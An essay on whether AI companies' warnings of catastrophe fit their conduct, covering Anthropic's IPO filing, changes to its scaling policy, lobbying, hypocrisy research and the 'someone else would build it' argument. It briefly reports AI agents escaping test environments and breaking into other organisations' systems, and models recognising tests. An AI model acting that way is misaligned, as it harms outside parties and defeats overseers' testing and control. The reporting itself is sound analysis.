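American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to discuss its risk factors, which are the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

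That test matters here because the magnitude is as large as it can be. Suppose an Anthropic executive saw a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the company. At the $1.7 trillion valuation of its first day of trading, the expected loss to shareholders alone would be $1.7 billion. A cautious lawyer would want to disclose a risk of that size. The warning is therefore equally compatible with Amodei's 25% and with a figure a hundred times lower.

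The law also makes it riskier for a company to leave out a danger than to disclose it. Under the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable for a false or missing material fact even if it made an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who sign the document (who must include the chief executive) and the underwriting banks are also liable unless they can show that they took proper care. Warnings also help the company in court if the share price falls. CBS News cites Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that long lists of risks are common in any case.

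But no rule forced Anthropic to mention existential risk explicitly, and few companies, if any, have suggested in a prospectus that their product could lead to human extinction. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), published before the filing, predicted that lawyers would describe the danger in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. This was about half right. Anthropic did write that failing to manage AI safety could hurt its brand and finances, but it also mentioned existential risk.

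Anthropic may have included the warning partly because Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment science, had publicly admitted weeks before the filing that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If the company had left the subject out, a plaintiff's lawyer could have quoted him against it. State of AI anticipated this. The legal risk makes the filing weaker evidence of what its signers believe. They may have included the warning because they believe it, or because their employees had made it impossible to leave out.

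Anthropic's statements about what it expects are better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than its statements about what "could" happen. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports one such statement to investors. Anthropic said it does not currently expect to be able to use Claude, its AI model, safely for fully autonomous design of new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. A company can be liable simply for stating an expectation it does not hold, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* in 2015. The admission is also commercially awkward, because it concerns a capability that investors hope will keep Anthropic ahead.

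### A danger and a business plan

After a close reading of Anthropic's October filing, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published in his newsletter thezvi, that the filing plays down the danger. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. By his reading, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

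On 18 November the Future of Life Institute published a condemnation of Anthropic for racing towards recursive self-improvement. Its signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning in public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that recursive self-improvement is their competitive advantage (Techkoll, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026).

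Anthropic can answer that the two statements are about different things. It wants Claude to do more and more of the research, and it says people must stay in control while Claude does so. Whether this distinction is real depends on how much people must still understand and decide for their oversight to count as "meaningful". The company already relies heavily on its models. In June 2026 it reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. People cannot review that much more code with the same care unless AI does much of the reviewing.

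In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress, and that none of its current models had crossed it. By 10 November, the phrase "may imminently meet" had become "has met", according to Techkoll, which cites CASRAI, a research administration body. Techkoll publishes articles that AI writes and an editor reviews, so the report deserves some caution, but securities law gives a company good reason to make such a change. In 2021, a federal appeals court held in a case about Google's parent company that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors when it has already come about. This pressure to update the wording was the main advantage of a legal filing over a blog post, where Anthropic could have left "may" in place for months.

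### The money

The prospectus also shows that Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, twelve times as much as the year before, and spent $12.65 billion to run the business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). More than half of the spending, $7.33 billion, went to computing. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

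Anthropic's headline loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is misleading, because about $72 billion of it is an accounting charge. The charge arose because the company's value went up, which raised the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent, but it has also made large spending commitments. The Los Angeles Times put planned spending on data centres and chips at $518 billion, while thezvi put total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion after the October filing. The totals may not cover the same contracts. On either figure, Anthropic has to grow very fast for years, because it owes much of the money whether or not it finds enough customers.

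It is harder to say how much goes to safety, because the prospectus gives no figure. In September Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research had gone to safety work during a sample week in July. That is a low share for a company founded on concern about safety, though it somewhat understates the effort because some safety research needs skilled people more than chips. One week is also a small sample. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much money and how many staff it devotes to safety.

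Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, is concerned that being publicly traded could put Anthropic under more pressure to protect its lead, IBTimes UK reported. The share structure gives the founders some protection from this pressure. They jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them. Investors can still sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to pay for computing power and keep staff. But shareholders could not simply overrule a decision by the founders to slow down, so the founders cannot blame shareholders if the company doesn't slow down.

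### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its most important promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which set out the safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. Anthropic would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and assign it a safety level, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It promised to pause if its models advanced faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Other companies then published similar frameworks.

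The policy bound Anthropic only loosely, since the company wrote the rules, ran the tests and could amend the text. It began to weaken well before 2026. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define level 4, including the warning signs that a model was approaching it, by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections but without that definition in place. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported this, and a spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy did specify which capabilities would require level 4, but the detailed warning signs were still missing.

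Version 3.0 followed on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer hold back a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company attributed the change to the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal rules. Anthropic had hoped other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would grow into industry standards or laws, but it said this had only partly happened. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

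Anthropic replaced the promise with several softer ones. It now publishes a safety roadmap with goals that people can grade it against. Every three to six months, it issues a report on the risks of its models, with some outside review. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do. Its leadership and board must approve large advances in capability.

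Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argued that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other later. In a second post, thezvi argued that if Anthropic's recommended rules for the industry describe what it would take to keep everyone safe, then by the company's own reasoning anything less is not enough, yet its plans for itself don't commit it to meeting those rules.

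Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the history of the company's policy with its valuation. The promise to pause was in place when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion and was still in place at $183 billion. Anthropic dropped it in the month when investors valued the company at $380 billion. The article rightly does not claim that the money caused the change, since Anthropic was growing so fast that almost any decision would have come soon after a record valuation.

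Kaplan's reasoning may well be sound for a single company that looks only at its next decision, but it undermines the promise to pause. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a commitment to pause matters only when pausing means falling behind. If the company would keep it only while nobody else was ahead, it was never much of a constraint, and people who joined or defended Anthropic because of it have a fair complaint. The change does not show that Anthropic stopped caring about safety, since a more cynical company could have kept the wording and ignored it.

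The softer promises have had some effect. One goal on the roadmap was to build an internal system that found ways around Anthropic's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders the company paid to do the same. Anthropic finished this in October 2026, nearly three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The work is useful, but Anthropic set the goal itself and was also the one to judge that it had been met.

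Anthropic has continued to change the policy. By August, when it published its *Risk Report* (2026), it had revised its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps develop new biological and chemical weapons. In the report, it judged the expected harm from known misalignment in its models to be low, but said the models might recognise tests more often than it believed. Techkoll, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic announced on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, that it had activated part of the policy. Under version 3.0, this does not mean a halt. Anthropic has said in its filings that it is considering a further update to keep people in control of how frontier models are developed.

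### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Both leading companies paused some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of that month. In late September it paused training and most other work that involved its most capable models using tools. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

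OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after it did badly in safety tests. Around the same time, Altman signalled that OpenAI would hold off on its own share offering, which the Los Angeles Times linked to mounting safety risks. These decisions are financially costly, and they are hard to explain if the company's concern is only for show.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the news that it was shelving GPT-6.1, according to Techkoll. If OpenAI used the time to fix what the tests had found, the process worked as it should, since a safety test is meant to delay a model until it passes. But this delayed only one product, whereas the protesters are asking companies to stop making models more capable.

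Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, listed actions by Anthropic that seemed to him to contradict its words, including half a trillion dollars' worth of computing deals and version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei replied with examples of the company's restraint, which thezvi sets out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He cited the delayed release of Anthropic's Mythos model, strict filters against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. He also cited a clash with the Pentagon, which had pressed Anthropic to relax its rules against using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous killing.

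Anthropic gave something up for most of the items on Amodei's list, as thezvi accepts, but few of them address Calvin's criticism. Refusing Chinese customers or the Pentagon limits who uses Claude and for what. Only one item, delaying Mythos, slowed the spread of a more capable model, and Anthropic had already trained it by then.

### Asking for laws, and lobbying against them

In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most capable models. The next month Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act, so that general models like GPT-4 would not automatically count as high-risk. In May 2025 he told the Senate that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous".

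SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was the clearest test of who would accept binding rules. It would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to. OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered xAI. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor that became law. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

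Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against candidates who want strict state rules on AI. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour regulation. OpenAI has since shifted its public position, and in September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules.

Amodei's November essay goes further than anything Altman has proposed. He wants American law to require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wants a legal speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on the pace of frontier development in general. This brings him close to the protesters outside his office, though he still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. ControlAI, a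 group that campaigns against superintelligence, distrusts this sort of overlap. Its *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a response to Anthropic's June warning about self-improving AI, accused the company of signalling concern to worried audiences and optimism to investors without committing itself to either.

A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which leaked this autumn, gives ControlAI some support for its case. The bill contained new federal safety rules but would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought some of its provisions were better than those of a rival bill, but he was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing.

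## Is it inconsistent to warn of a technology and build it?

Many people see a contradiction between AI company leaders' warnings and their conduct. When a company warns of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on faster development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it. The inconsistency charge is that warning of a catastrophe from AI is incompatible with building advanced AI. The charge fails logically, but people who make it often mean a more specific accusation, and some of those accusations are much harder to answer.

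### The missing premise

A person can consistently warn that advanced AI may kill everyone and also build it, if they think their involvement lowers the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dario Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% if Anthropic stays out of the field and at 10% if it takes part, because he thinks Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place. He can honestly warn of the 10% risk that remains and keep building, since by his own estimates quitting would raise it to 12%.

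Elon Musk has reconciled warning about AI with building it in another way, by saying that the good scenario outweighs the bad one. Someone can believe this without thinking that their own company makes AI any safer.

To show a contradiction, critics need the further premise that nobody may help build something they believe has a serious chance of killing everyone, whatever other people do and whatever the benefits. Anyone who accepted this premise, gave the warning and built AI anyway would be acting against their own principles. The premise is not absurd, since many doctors refuse to take part in executions even though someone less skilled may do the job and cause more pain. But neither Amodei nor Musk has accepted it, so critics have to argue for it.

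Critics can also accept the principle but dispute the estimates of risk. If Anthropic's presence speeds up its rivals, it may raise the overall risk. In that case Amodei is mistaken about the effect of his work, which is a serious fault but not an inconsistency.

Even a real mismatch between someone's words and actions may not be hypocrisy. The philosophers Isserow and Klein point out that such mismatches are common, because people change their minds about moral questions and sometimes act from weakness of will. Sam Altman, for example, may be less afraid of superintelligence than he was in 2015.

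### Are the warnings marketing?

Many critics think the leaders do not mean what they say. Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Warnings that a product might overpower humanity presumably also make it seem capable of routine office work. BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* (2026) describes the critics' view that frightening talk raises share prices and encourages regulators to stand aside, because supposedly only these companies can build the technology responsibly. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, thinks the companies instead want rules that protect their own worst practices and make life harder for smaller and foreign competitors.

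Anthropic gave these critics a good example in June 2026. Three days after announcing its draft prospectus, it said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. Bode described the resulting coverage as free marketing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quoted the statement and dismissed announcements of this kind as a way to "manufacture public trust". The timing lends some support to this criticism, and the statement was easy to make because it did not commit Anthropic to anything.

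Still, this would be a risky way to sell shares. If governments had believed Anthropic's warnings, they might have slowed the company down just as it was seeking investors. Other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. Yampolskiy recalls that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and that oil companies rejected concerns about climate change despite knowing better. Jensen Huang of Nvidia calls the fears about AI a distraction and still sells an enormous number of AI chips, so it is evidently possible to sell AI without frightening people.

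The early history also counts against the marketing theory. Altman published his first warning ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he had no model to sell. Some people who now give the same warning have no product to sell either. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026).

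The companies' record on regulation is more mixed. OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 fits Bode's account well, because the bill would not have applied to small rivals. Anthropic's qualified support for the bill does not fit his account. Altman's turn against government licensing could reflect self-interest or a change of mind.

A warning can be both profitable and sincere. A company that sells burglar alarms gains from talk about burglary, but its warnings may still be accurate. There is good evidence that AI companies use the danger to their advantage, and much less evidence that their leaders invented it.

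### Asking others for restraint

A different accusation is that leaders ask others to hold back but do not do so themselves. Musk is the clearest case, because he signed the 2023 pause letter and founded xAI the same year. On a strict reading, he kept to the letter's terms, because xAI released its first model in November, after the six-month pause would have ended, and the model was weaker than GPT-4, the letter's upper limit. But when he asked AI developers to pause, he was preparing to compete with them.

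Amodei's position is easier to defend because he asks for laws that would bind Anthropic too. A rich woman who campaigns for higher taxes is not a hypocrite if she doesn't pay extra in the meantime, because she wants a rule that covers everyone. Amodei could fairly be called a hypocrite if he condemned OpenAI for racing but excused Anthropic for doing the same.

Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, develop a definition of hypocrisy that helps to separate such cases. They imagine two students, Jeff and Kate, who both cheat in the admission test for law school. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she can fairly ask who he is to blame her, although she did cheat. Blaming others for a fault he shares is not enough to make Jeff a hypocrite, because he might feel remorse and blame himself just as much. Adding that a hypocrite fails to blame himself is also not enough, because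 the definition would then include a person who once made a rude remark, has since forgotten it and has become more considerate.

Fritz and Miller conclude that hypocrisy lies in a person's dispositions. A hypocrite is at fault for breaking a moral rule and is disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking it, without a good reason for the difference. The last condition matters a great deal for AI companies. A leader who criticises reckless rivals and excuses his own company may believe he has a good reason to, because his company takes more care. If he is right, he is not a hypocrite by this definition.

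Philosophers commonly hold that hypocrites lose the standing to blame, meaning the right to reproach others for the same fault. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites violate the equality of persons because they shield themselves from moral criticism while exposing others to it, and so treat others' interests as less important than their own. Fritz and Miller also base their explanation on equality, but they want it to cover unexpressed blame too. In their view, people have the right to blame one another because they are equals under morality. Hypocrites make an exception of themselves, so they reject the basis of their own right and forfeit it.

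The philosopher Macalester Bell has objected that people also blame others in petty, mean or arrogant ways without losing the right to blame. Fritz and Miller answer that only the hypocrite rejects the equality on which that right depends. This explains why hypocrisy might be special, but it is not obvious that rejecting the basis of a right is enough to forfeit it, since someone who denies that anybody has property rights does not lose his house by doing so.

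Even if Fritz and Miller are right, Musk may have lost only his own standing to reproach other companies for racing. Yoshua Bengio signed the same letter but did not go on to found a rival to OpenAI, so he kept his. Nor does Musk's conduct excuse the other companies if they were wrong to race.

### Why "you do it too" does not refute a warning

A warning, unlike blame, is a claim about the world, so a smoker who tells his son that cigarettes cause cancer is correct no matter how many he smokes.

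Climate scientists have dealt with this confusion for years. Inside Climate News' *Climate Scientists’ Personal Carbon Footprints Come Under Scrutiny* describes how Anthony Watts, a prominent climate contrarian, published what he presented as aerial photographs of six climate scientists' homes and accused the scientists of hypocrisy because none of the roofs had solar panels. Three of the scientists later said that they did have panels, which the photographs had missed. Carbon dioxide would warm the planet by the same amount even if none of the six had panels.

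A speaker's conduct matters when the audience has to take his word for something. Few people outside OpenAI can check what its unreleased models do, so anyone who hears Altman describe them is relying on him and can reasonably ask whether he acts as if he believes what he says. But no one needs to trust Altman to examine the argument that training rewards a system's behaviour but doesn't reveal its aims.

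*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people mostly point out someone's inconsistency in order to dismiss a message that threatens them. This may well describe some of those who dismiss talk of extinction, but not the protesters, who accept the message and want the leaders to act on it. The protesters still have reason to be careful with the word "hypocrite". O'Brien and Whelan note in *Hypocrisy in Politics* that people use the accusation to deny someone the standing to speak, and protesters who silenced Amodei this way would lose one of the best-known people warning of the same danger.

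### Broken promises

The clearest broken promise is OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its superintelligence alignment team. The company named an amount and a purpose, and did not make the pledge conditional on what its rivals did.

Anthropic's promise to pause is a harder case, because the company withdrew it openly, under a policy that had always allowed amendments. Withdrawing a promise is not quite the same as breaking it, but it can let down people who relied on it just as badly.

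Leaders cannot answer this accusation by saying that AI is safer with their company in the field. That argument might explain why OpenAI builds AI, but not why it failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised. Broken promises also weaken the argument. Amodei's case for building AI depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors, and its safety commitments are among the few signs of care that outsiders can check.

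This accusation, however, applies only to companies that made promises, and it does not establish that building advanced AI is wrong. The protesters would still have been outside OpenAI's office if the company had kept every promise.

### Risk without consent

During his hunger strike, Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI told Futurism that the companies have no right to do what they are doing, "which is consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". His complaint doesn't depend on whether anyone is being honest.

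Suppose the leader of an AI company keeps his promises, does whatever he asks of others, and sincerely believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. He builds it because he thinks his company makes the danger smaller. A woman in Nairobi bears that risk too, and nobody has asked her. The leader's conduct is consistent with his beliefs, but this gives him no authority over her life. His sincerity may even count against him, because people usually judge someone who knowingly endangers others more harshly than someone who does so unknowingly.

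The charge of inconsistency seems to fall more lightly on Mark Zuckerberg, who has never said that AI could end the world, than on Amodei, who has been fairly candid about the danger. If the public punished only those who speak up, leaders would learn to keep quiet. But Zuckerberg has heard the same warnings as everyone else in the industry, and someone who builds a possibly dangerous product has a duty to find out whether it is dangerous. He could be negligent even if he sincerely believes there is nothing to fear.

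A defender of the companies can point out that everyone imposes some risk on strangers. Drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission, and a ban on all risk without consent would rule out cars, aircraft and power stations. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable principle, under which people have a right not to have others expose them to risk, but this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets this standard because nearly everyone benefits from roads, legislatures set the rules and drivers generally have to carry insurance.

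The best reply uses the leader's own estimate. If his company lowers the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 10%, it makes the woman in Nairobi safer, so she has little reason to complain. For the same reason, a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient without waiting for consent. Advanced AI might also cure diseases that would otherwise kill her, so holding it back could harm her.

This is a strong reply if the estimate is right, but the public is not unconscious, so governments can ask people what they want. The person who says the risk has fallen is also the one who profits from going ahead. The risks also differ greatly in size. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, or roughly one person in 7,000. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 50 years would be one in 500 each year, about fourteen times as high. Insurers can also compensate a crash victim's family,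 but nobody would be left to compensate after extinction.

So the objection survives in a more modest form than Reichstadter's. A private company should not decide on everyone's behalf that the risk is worth taking, even if its leaders are honest and their calculations are correct. This does not mean that nobody may ever build advanced AI. An elected government could answer much of the complaint by authorising the work under public rules, although Congress cannot consent for people in Kenya. Amodei concedes part of this when he asks for binding laws. Irreplaceable's demand for a freeze until Congress legislates follows from the objection more directly than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban.

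### Two opposite conclusions from the same conduct

Protesters and sceptics both quote the leaders' warnings but draw opposite conclusions. Futurism reported that Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race, speaking to reporters at a 2026 march in San Francisco that started outside Anthropic, said that both researchers and "the lab CEOs themselves" had said the risk was real. He sees the warnings as evidence of danger and a reason for the companies to stop.

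Sceptics point out that the companies have not stopped building. Chen, a critic quoted by Moneywise, says that if a company really believed it could destroy civilisation, the accountable thing would be to build nothing more until safety was assured. He advises workers to treat AI companies' warnings like advertisements for medicines. Newport, a computer scientist, asks the labs in *Dear AI Companies* to stop pretending to be the "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology". He thinks companies can build very useful products on today's generative AI without any fear of moving towards catastrophe. The linguist Emily Bender sees the warnings as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), and says they draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation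 of workers.

Protesters say that someone who believed the warnings *should* stop building, but sceptics who question the leaders' sincerity have to assume that such a person *would* stop. That assumption is doubtful, because sincere fear of a technology can be a reason to build it. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade the American government to take up atomic research because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first.

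How much a leader's decision to build AI reveals about his beliefs depends on how many people who sincerely feared AI would build it anyway. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a leader believes his own warnings, and thinks that 90% of non-believers in his position would build AI. If half of sincere believers would build it too, learning that he builds it lowers the chance that he is sincere from 50% to about 36%. If only a tenth of believers would, the chance falls to 10%. Sceptics who infer insincerity from building have a strong case only if almost nobody who feared AI would build it, and many leaders have offered reasons for building it despite their fears.

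The protesters' inference also has a weakness. A chief executive who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his own interest, and people give extra weight to such admissions. But if the warnings attract customers and investors, they are weaker evidence. Protesters therefore cannot easily call the warnings marketing and also cite them as proof of the danger. Sceptics have a similar problem, because AI could be dangerous even if Altman was insincere. Hinton and Bengio are also worried, for reasons that do not depend on what Altman believes.

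### How audiences judge such speakers

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) proposed that condemning a bad act signals that the speaker does not commit it, and that people resent hypocrites because this signal is false. The researchers tested this in five studies using short stories about everyday wrongs. In the first, 619 people read about cases such as a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam and an athlete using banned drugs. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they did not know how that character behaved, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*.

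In the third study, 451 people judged characters who did something wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Some characters had first condemned the act, some had falsely denied doing it, and some had said nothing. The average ratings were 32 for the hypocrites, 36 for the liars and 45 for those who had said nothing, with higher scores more favourable. In a replication with 338 people, participants again rated liars lower than those who had said nothing. But the gap between hypocrites and liars was only 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size, so the evidence that people dislike hypocrites even more than liars is weaker.

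The fourth study is the most relevant to AI companies. Its "honest hypocrites" condemned an act but admitted to sometimes doing it themselves, and participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, admitting to an unrelated wrong did not help. Altman and Amodei openly build advanced AI, so in this respect they resemble the honest hypocrites. If Jordan and colleagues are right, people should resent them less for openly building what they warn about than for false signals of care, such as OpenAI's unkept pledge of computing power. But participants who forgive illegal downloads might be less forgiving about a risk to their lives.

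In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two online surveys on whether audiences still follow a hypocrite's advice. Each participant read one of 18 versions of a story about a fictional climate researcher who gives a talk on saving energy. In some versions, for example, the researcher flies regularly to lectures or has a large home with a high energy bill. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible when they practice what they preach* (2016) puts the number of participants at about 3,000, while Inside Climate News puts it at about 5,000.

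The researcher's energy use at home mattered most. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, a researcher with low home energy use averaged 0.55 and one with high use averaged 0.00. Under 30% of the participants who found the researcher least credible intended to save energy at home, compared with nearly 90% of those who found him most credible. These effects were large even among people who already thought climate change was important. Buying carbon offsets improved the researcher's image but did not fully repair it.

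Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, repeated the test with 3,646 people. This time the researcher also recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power, and participants were asked how much they supported it. High energy use at home again lowered his credibility, from 0.51 to 0.07. But it lowered support for most of the policies by only about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and for renewable energy the drop was too small to be statistically significant. If people respond to AI leaders in a similar way, Amodei's business could greatly reduce his personal credibility without much reducing support for the laws he recommends.

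Attari and colleagues also tested whether a speaker can regain credibility. In a study of another 1,772 participants, they told some that the researcher used to fly all over the world or waste energy at home but had since cut back, partly or completely. Even a partial change restored his credibility to about the level of someone with a low carbon footprint. This suggests that audiences might trust a company's warnings more if it held back some of its own development. But the participants were judging invented scientists, and neither group of psychologists tested the head of an AI company, who would have to give up far more than a researcher who cuts back on flights or home energy use.

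## Is "someone else would build it" a good reason?

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would get start-up-style pay. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. The emails came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces them.

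Altman's email is an early statement of the replaceability argument, which holds that if one developer stepped back, another, perhaps less careful, would do the same work. AI companies have relied on this defence ever since.

### Who "someone else" was

The "someone else" Musk had in mind was Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. At the trial in April 2026, Musk testified that he had talked to Page in 2015 and worried that Page was not taking the risks seriously. He said Page called him a "specieist" for favouring people over digital life. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk told the court this was the reason OpenAI exists.

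The founders wanted OpenAI to be more careful than Google. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. Within two years the founders were also worried about each other. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to Musk in September 2017 that OpenAI was meant to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". Both men had feared a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, but Sutskever thought the structure Musk was asking for could make Musk the dictator.

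All seven of Anthropic's co-founders had worked at OpenAI, and they said they left to build a company that put safety first from the start, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons for such a company to train frontier models itself. Some of the worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how safety changes as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

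Those are reasons to want a careful organisation at the frontier, but they do not establish that AI would arrive without Anthropic. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, adds that step explicitly. It calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the ground to others. By September the "someone else" had changed again, this time to authoritarian powers. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to those powers.

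OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Musk presented xAI in 2023 as an alternative to Google and OpenAI, and Sutskever left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Each may have been right about the people they distrusted, but each also added a competitor to the race.

### What the argument has to show

For the argument to justify a careful company's decision to build, three things have to be true:

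1. Advanced AI will arrive at about the same time whether or not the careful company works on it.
2. A careful company at the front makes the outcome safer.
3. The company's presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel that gain.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the careful company stays out. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of building advanced AI first, in which case the risk is 10%. If a rival builds it first instead, the risk is r. The total risk if the company enters is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × r, so entering lowers the risk only if r is below about 24.3%.

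| What happens | Careful company's risk | Rivals' risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It enters and rivals do not change | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| It enters and rivals become more careful | 10% | 15% | 13.5% |
| It enters and rivals become less careful | 10% | 24.3% | 20% |
| It enters and everyone becomes less careful | 13% | 23% | 20% |
| It enters and sets off a much faster race | 10% | 30% | 24% |

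The careful company's entry does more harm than good if it makes the rivals more than about 4.3 points riskier. If the race also makes the careful company cut corners, a three-point increase in risk at each company is enough to cancel the benefit.

In this example, the company's influence on its rivals matters more than its own care, because a rival wins 70% of the time. Making its own AI perfectly safe would lower the total risk only to 14% if its rivals did not change. A company that defends itself mainly by describing its own precautions therefore leaves out the larger factor, which is its effect on rivals.

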